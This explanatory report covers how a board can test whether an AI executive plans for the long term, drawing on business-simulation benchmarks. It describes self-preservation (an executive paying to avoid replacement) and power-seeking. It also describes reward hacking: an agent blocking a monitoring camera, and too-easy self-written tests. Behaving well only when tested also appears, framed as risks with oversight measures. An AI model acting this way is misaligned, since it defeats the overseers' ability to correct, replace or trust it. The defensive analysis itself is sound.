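An executive that never starts Project B leaves an auditor little to find, so the board has to test whether its executive plans for ten years. A ten-year score doesn't guarantee this. The system may have learned shorter-sighted habits in training, or it may lack a skill it needs to carry out a long plan, such as remembering earlier work. The two faults need different remedies, since a longer scoring period won't improve the system's memory and fixing its memory won't correct short-sighted habits.

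### Early success and later dismissal

One of the first comparisons of human and AI chief executives ran from February to July 2024. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), 344 people played a game based on real data from the car industry. AI did better than the human players on profitability and market share but coped badly with sudden shocks. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, 2024) adds that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o and that, after a market shock, the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best human players.

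GPT-4o may have chased early growth and kept too little in reserve, or it may not have known what to do in a crisis. Its dismissal is consistent with both explanations. The model is also long out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a much longer test in which a board can dismiss the agent. It had 15 models each run a football club for 20 simulated years, trading players, negotiating contracts and investing in facilities and young players. The board judges results and finances together. A dismissed agent can restart up to three times, but restarting lowers its score. The score rewards trophies in every season and the club's average net worth over the last three seasons.

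Early results were a poor guide to final ones. In one of the three simulated worlds, the models' ranking after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with their final ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro led after five and ten years but finished 12th, while Claude Fable 5 rose from fifth to first. The correlation reached 0.78 by year 15. In a separate contest, where the models ran rival clubs in one league, Gemini 3 Flash led after five years but finished 13th of 16 after two late dismissals. A board that chose its executive after a five-year trial could easily have picked the wrong one.

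### Running for a year without planning for one

Many agents gradually stop managing. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models an online shop to run for 365 simulated days. Each model had three runs with a minimal set of tools and three with Hermes, a framework that adds memory, planning and programming tools, for a total of 48 runs. The shop starts with 3,000 yuan, and the score is its net assets after the last orders have settled.

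The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, averaged about 59,000 yuan. Three people with no e-commerce experience averaged 218,000, so the best AI result was 27.3% of the human average. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than a simple rule-based program.

In their online post about *MerchantBench*, Shi and colleagues warn that running for a long time does not necessarily make an agent long-horizon. They distinguish two kinds of failure. An agent loses operational coherence when it intervenes less and less and stops following up its decisions. It loses strategic coherence when it stays active but drifts from its goal or keeps a policy that isn't working. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision windows. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that removing weak products would send more customers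 to the others, and its range shrank from 47 products to three.

Neither of these failures looks like impatience. An impatient executive gives up later profit to get something now, as in the cut to customer support, but Kimi K2.6 gave up eight months of possible profit and got nothing for it.

Some agents failed by spending too much on the future. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models through a simulated year of online retailing, five times each. Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, typically after the agent had bought stock it never sold. Two runs by GPT-5.5 failed on day 17, before the company had received any revenue.

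The most profitable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a different weakness. It turned 100,000 yuan into 1.43 million on average, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraudulent suppliers, who received 18% of its spending on orders. Across all models, 943 of the 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers involved a combination of product and supplier that the agent dealt with at least twice. No message told the agents which supplier had sent a faulty batch, so they had to connect a late loss to an earlier purchase. For 17 of the 18 models, the fraudulent suppliers' share of completed negotiations rose later in the year. A failure to learn explains this rise better than carelessness about what happens after the scored period, though the two could look alike near the period's end.

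### Knowing the right plan and not following it

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) had 12 models each run a simulated start-up for a year, starting with $200,000. An agent does best by working repeatedly for a few clients, because a client's trust can halve the work each job needs. But about a third of the clients offer jobs that turn out to be at least three times as large as advertised. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with $1.27m on average, but seven of the 12 models ended with less than they started with.

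Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its three runs although it had worked out much of the right strategy. In one run, it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could finish a job in time, and a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four jobs without checking them. He and colleagues describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. But they had instructed every agent to run several jobs at once when possible, and the model may have dropped its one-job rule partly to follow that instruction.

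Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar problem in the shared football league. It noted in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players, and in year 19 that it should spend its reserves on young players. It still finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent, most of which counted for little in the score. Impatience doesn't easily explain this either.

A board can separate the effects of ability and horizon by changing the executive's memory or tools while keeping its objective the same. YC-Bench normally shows the agent its last 20 turns and a notepad. When He and colleagues raised the limit to 30 turns, the average final funds of GPT-5.4 Mini rose by 123% and those of Gemini 3 Flash by 27%, though GPT-5.4 did worse. In MerchantBench, Qwen3.7-Max earned nearly three times as much with Hermes as with minimal tools, although its results with Hermes varied widely between runs. If an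 executive makes more patient decisions once it has better notes, poor memory was at least part of the reason for its short-term decisions.

Overly pessimistic forecasts can also look like impatience. An executive that refuses Project B may be discounting later cash at more than 20% a year, or it may be using the owners' 8% but expecting the new pump to earn less than $0.34m a quarter, when the true figure is $0.6m. To tell which, the board should ask for a forecast from a separate copy of the system that doesn't know the decision, because the executive may adjust its own forecast to justify its choice.

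### Changing priorities by prompt or by training

If the problem is what the executive values, the board can rewrite its instructions or ask the developer to retrain it. Foster and Rawski compared these remedies in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In each of 1,000 problems, the model was told how much two to five business strategies would each benefit shareholders, employees, customers and society, and chose one. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight the model gave each group.

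Without special instructions, the model favoured employees and shareholders. Telling it that it worked for a profit-maximising company moved its choices towards that goal, but it sometimes still picked a "more balanced" option that paid shareholders less. The prompt also told the model to explain why the best option for shareholders was right, which indirectly told it to choose that option. The researchers then trained versions of the model on 10,000 problems, each with a preferred and a non-preferred answer. Training made the choices more stable and brought them closer to the intended weights than prompting did.

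The training had side effects. The version trained to behave like a non-profit answered a personality questionnaire quite differently. For instance, its average agreement with a statement about refusing to use flattery to get a raise fell from 4.82 to 1.98. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence about behaviour, but a developer that retrains an executive to be more patient should repeat its other safety tests afterwards.

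Foster and Rawski tested how the model weighed groups of people against one another, but they didn't vary when the benefits would arrive. Training may well work better than prompting for time preferences too, but their experiment doesn't establish that. The earlier evidence that most leading models follow a stated interest rate suggests that a prompt may be enough for simple choices. Foster and Rawski argue that owners of AI agents may not need incentives such as share options, and that the remaining losses will come from imprecision in conveying the owners' values to the system. A board has three ways to measure that imprecision for its time horizon.

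### Offering paired investments

The most direct test is to offer the executive a choice between money now and more money later. If it chooses $1.00 today over $1.30 in a year, at equal risk, it is discounting at more than 30% a year. If it chooses the $1.30, its rate is at most 30%. The board can narrow the range by varying the amounts.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write investment proposals that look like the company's ordinary ones. State the cash flows, keep the risk equal, and give the company plenty of cash, since a company close to bankruptcy may be right to refuse even a 30% return.
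2. Vary the delay and the return separately, and change the order and wording of the options.
3. Record the choices and estimate the implied rate at each delay.
4. Repeat the test with the cash flows removed, so that the executive has to forecast them from company records.

If the owners want a return of 8% a year, the board could use these amounts. Each is the single payment the company would receive for investing $1m today.

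| Delay | Refuse (returns 6%) | Break-even (8%) | Approve (returns 10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | $1.06m | $1.08m | $1.10m |
| 3 years | $1.19m | $1.26m | $1.33m |
| 5 years | $1.34m | $1.47m | $1.61m |
| 10 years | $1.79m | $2.16m | $2.59m |

A reasonable pass mark is an implied rate between 7% and 9% at every delay, and correct decisions on at least 95% of the proposals that return 6% or 10%. The board needs about 100 proposals for each combination of delay and return. With that many, a system that gets 10% of them wrong would pass a given combination only about 6% of the time.

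The estimate should separate impatience from inconsistency, much as Foster and Rawski's method separates the model's priorities from random variation in its choices. Suppose the chance that the executive approves a project is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(R − r))),

where R is the project's annual return in per cent, r is the executive's implied discount rate, and s measures how consistent it is. With r at 8 and s at 2, it approves 98% of the projects that return 10%. With s at 1, it approves only 88% and fails the test, though it is no more impatient. With r at 12 and s at 2, it approves about 2%, which is a real horizon problem.

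If the executive passes when the proposals state the cash flows but fails when it has to forecast them, it probably has a forecasting problem. If it fails both versions and understands the figures, the developer should look at the discount rate. If its implied discount rate falls steeply as the delay grows, the board should expect it to cancel long projects when their start dates arrive.

### Moving the end date

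The second method varies only when scoring ends. The developer restarts a simulated company from the same morning many times, telling the executive in half the runs that scoring will end in six months and in the other half that it will end in five years. Both groups of runs have the same random events. The developer then compares how much the executive spends on customer support, maintenance and research over the next three months in each group.

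The right result depends on the score, so the developer should run the comparison twice.

| Score | If spending falls when the end is near | If spending stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final cash only | The executive responds to its score | It overlooks the date, or is more patient than its score |
| Cash plus a sound terminal value | It has a short horizon, or ignores the terminal value | It takes later value into account |

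To pass, the executive should keep its spending steady under the score with a terminal value and change it under the cash score. The change shows that the executive noticed the date. Without this second requirement, a system that never read the instruction would pass.

"Steady" needs a number. Suppose the board will tolerate a difference of 5%, and support spending varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10%. With 128 runs in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 points either side of the measured difference. The executive passes if the whole interval lies between −5% and +5%. With only 32 runs in each group, the interval would extend 5 points either side, so almost no system could pass. (The shared random events reduce the number needed.)

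FM-Bench offers some evidence that stronger models respond more to an end date. Wang and colleagues compared how often each model invested in facilities and its youth academy in years 2 to 16 and in years 17 to 20. Claude Fable 5, which had the highest average score, went from 2.4 investments a season to 0.8. Gemini 3.5 Flash, near the bottom, went from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between the change in investment and the final score was −0.58.

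Taken alone, that correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was the strongest of several that the researchers examined. Within each simulated world, it was only about −0.3, which could easily arise by chance with 15 models. Every run ended in year 20, so the models may have been responding to the club's age rather than the approaching end. The developer could test this by moving the end to year 25 and telling the agents. If they are responding to the end, the cuts should move to years 22 to 25.

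Cutting slow investments was the right response to the FM-Bench score, because after year 17 a new academy has little time to pay off. An owner who planned to keep the club would see the same cuts as short-termism, and might see Gemini 3.5 Flash as patient when it had only failed to account for the end. The test therefore matters most for capable systems, which are more likely to detect what the score leaves out.

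One MerchantBench run contained an accidental version of this test. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered day 285 as the end of the run and stopped filling empty places in its shop. That would have been sensible with three days left, because a new product starts with a fifth of normal exposure to customers and takes two weeks to reach its peak, but 83 days remained. The agent corrected itself only after day 285 had passed. This is a single run, but it suggests that an agent's belief about the end date can change its investment even when the real date hasn't changed.

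### Comparing the weeks around a scoring date

The third method works on a real company because it uses ordinary records. The board compares the executive's spending and announcements in the four weeks before each scoring date with those in the four weeks after. An executive with a short horizon will tend to announce good news early and delay spending and bad news until the score is final.

A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because business activity varies during the year anyway. For example, customers may place large orders at the end of a quarter whether or not anyone is scoring the executive. To allow for this, the board could randomly choose two of the four quarter-ends as scoring dates at the start of each year and tell the executive which ones. The other two then show the normal pattern. The table gives invented figures for the pump maker's weekly support spending.

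| | Four weeks before | Four weeks after | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarter-ends with a score | $88,000 | $109,000 | $21,000 |
| Quarter-ends without a score | $98,000 | $101,000 | $3,000 |

The extra rise of $18,000 a week suggests that the executive delays support until it has been scored. The board could pass the executive only if the confidence interval rules out an extra rise of more than $5,000 a week.

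For announcements, the board can count how many forecasts later proved too optimistic. If 30 of 40 forecasts issued just before scoring dates were too optimistic, but only 20 of 40 issued at other times were, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The executive passes if the two proportions are about equal. The board should also check how long the executive waited to report each piece of bad news after learning of it.

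One company provides only two scored quarter-ends a year under this scheme, which is too few for a reliable answer about spending. A developer with 40 companies would have 80 a year. A company that scores its executive once every five years can rely on this method only in simulation.

An executive may change its behavior near a scoring date for reasons other than raising its score. In E-Commerce Bench, missed shipping deadlines were concentrated in the first and last two weeks of the year, partly because some agents stopped shipping near the end. Those agents would generally have scored higher if they had shipped more, because payments still awaiting release counted towards their score. The board should therefore check whether a change helped the executive's score before calling it short-termism.

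### Systems that recognise a test

An executive may behave patiently because it has noticed that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Later models may be better at this.

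Many business benchmarks are openly simulations. The agent in YC-Bench is told that it is running a start-up "in a business simulation", so the results show how agents act when they can tell that nothing real is at stake. Agents can also easily recognise paired investments as a test, just as the chatbot recognised a standard experiment on impatience.

To make the test harder to recognise, the board can use real proposals from past years, change the names and amounts, and mix them into the executive's ordinary work. It can also label half of them as an exercise. If the implied discount rate is 8% on the labelled proposals and 20% on the others, the executive is behaving differently when it thinks the choice is real. A difference of less than one percentage point is reassuring, but only if the executive believed the unlabelled proposals were real.

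Ordinary records are harder to fake. To pass the comparison around scoring dates, the executive has to maintain its support spending on real dates, which is what the board wants anyway. But no test of everyday decisions can rule out a system that behaves well until it gets an unusually valuable opportunity. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing sufficiently capable long-term planning agents may be dangerous or uninformative, because such an agent could recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

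### What a longer horizon makes worthwhile

Passing all these tests would confirm that the executive looks far ahead, but looking far ahead brings its own risks. An agent that cares about the next ten years has more reason to stay in charge than one that cares about the next quarter, and it gains more from money, information and computing power because it can use them in more decisions.

Suppose the executive expects to earn the company $50,000 a quarter more than any successor would. Staying in charge indefinitely is then worth $0.45m to it with a quarterly γ of 0.9, or about $2.6m with the owners' γ of 0.981. An executive that maximised its score would be willing to spend up to that much of the company's money to avoid replacement. Counting a successor's returns in its score removes the short-termism caused by a threat of dismissal, but doesn't solve this problem. The executive still prefers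 to stay if it thinks it does the job better, and it may be wrong about that.

A longer horizon also makes present harm easier to justify. Suppose a project does $1m of damage now and gains $3m in ten years. At γ = 0.9 the executive values the gain at $0.04m and rejects the project. At γ = 0.981 it values the gain at $1.39m and accepts. Owners may want this trade if the $1m is their own money, but they may not if the damage falls on customers or neighbours. A score based on shareholder return may leave that damage out.

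*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It shows that, in environments with certain symmetries, most possible reward functions make it optimal for a far-sighted agent to keep its options open. Shutdown usually closes options, so an optimal agent will often avoid it. Cohen and colleagues propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents.

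The mathematics describes perfectly optimal agents, but a trained model may have learned habits that don't maximise its reward. It also covers "most reward functions", which may not include the ones developers choose. Many of the agents in the business simulations couldn't keep a shop properly stocked for a year, so a ten-year scheme to stay in power seems well beyond them. But the improvements in memory and planning that would make them good executives would also make such a scheme more feasible.

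A short horizon isn't safe in itself, because an executive that cares only about this quarter could still mislead the board or take dangerous risks. A longer horizon can discourage misconduct, because being caught later matters more to the executive. The argument is therefore strongest for capable systems with wide powers, and much weaker for systems that need approval for every large payment.

### Short-horizon training with human approval

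Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to get long-term plans without training an agent on long-term results. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and an overseer judges how useful it looks for the long-term goal. Ordinary training would also count discounted later rewards, but MONA trains each action only on

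r₁ + a₁,

where r₁ is the immediate reward and a₁ is the overseer's approval. Later results never flow back to the action, so the agent can't learn a trick merely because it paid off several steps later.

In one experiment with MONA, an agent on a simple grid earns a reward for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to block the camera first and then push in more boxes. With MONA, the agent didn't learn to block the camera, because that step earned no immediate reward and the overseer didn't approve of it. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it for writing tests that were too easy, and MONA prevented this.

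At the pump maker, the executive could try a similar trick by buying the firm that supplies the board's customer surveys and then improving the results. Training on ten-year results would reinforce the purchase if it raised the executive's score. Under MONA, training would reinforce it only if the overseer thought the purchase was good when the executive proposed it. MONA doesn't prevent deception in a single step, so the executive could still learn to write misleading proposals that win approval. Hindsight ratings, like those in the shopping study, may help.

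The main drawback of MONA is that the executive can miss out on good strategies that its reviewers fail to appreciate. Their judgement takes the place of the share price in quarterly scoring, and it can be short-sighted in the same way. Reviewers who discounted distant cash as heavily as the short-sighted investors did would turn down Project B. Unlike an agent trained on ten years of results, the executive would never learn from Project B's profits that the reviewers had underestimated the project.

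The researchers tested MONA on small tasks, so we don't know how much good strategy a company would lose by using it. A developer could estimate the loss in simulation by training one executive on ten-year results and another with approval, then comparing the companies' true values and how many harmful tricks each executive used. The loss may be small for a company whose board understands its business well. It is likely to be larger where an AI's main advantage would be finding plans no human would think of.

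### Powers to keep outside the objective

Whichever training method the developer uses, the executive shouldn't control the decisions that keep it accountable. The board should reserve at least these powers.

| Power the board keeps | What the executive could do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Replacing, retraining or shutting down the system | Protect its own position |
| Setting the score, its dates and the terminal value | Raise its score without earning a better return |
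| Appointing auditors and storing the decision log | Hide mistakes or misconduct |
| Issuing shares, taking large loans, and buying or selling companies | Move costs onto owners or past the end date |
| Creating copies of the system and changing its access rights or computing budget | Act where nobody is watching, or keep running after its replacement |
| Setting limits on safety and on harm to outsiders | Treat serious harm as an acceptable business cost |

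A power is outside the objective when the executive has no technical means to use it and earns no reward for influencing how the board uses it. A penalty alone isn't reliable. If obstructing its replacement lowers the executive's score by $2m but staying in charge raises it by $2.6m, the executive will obstruct it. Separate passwords and payment approvals don't depend on setting the penalty correctly.

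The executive can still advise on these matters, because it may know better than anyone whether a loan or an acquisition makes sense. But the board also needs advice from someone else, and enough time to consider it. If the executive sends 200 urgent requests a week, the board may start approving them automatically, which would leave the executive making the decisions in practice.

The executive could also make itself hard to replace without breaking any rule, for instance by keeping supplier agreements in notes that only it can interpret. The board can test for this by handing the company to a backup system or a human team for a week each year, on a date the executive doesn't choose. If the stand-in can't pay suppliers, answer customers and find the reasons for current projects, the board doesn't yet have a practical way to dismiss its executive.
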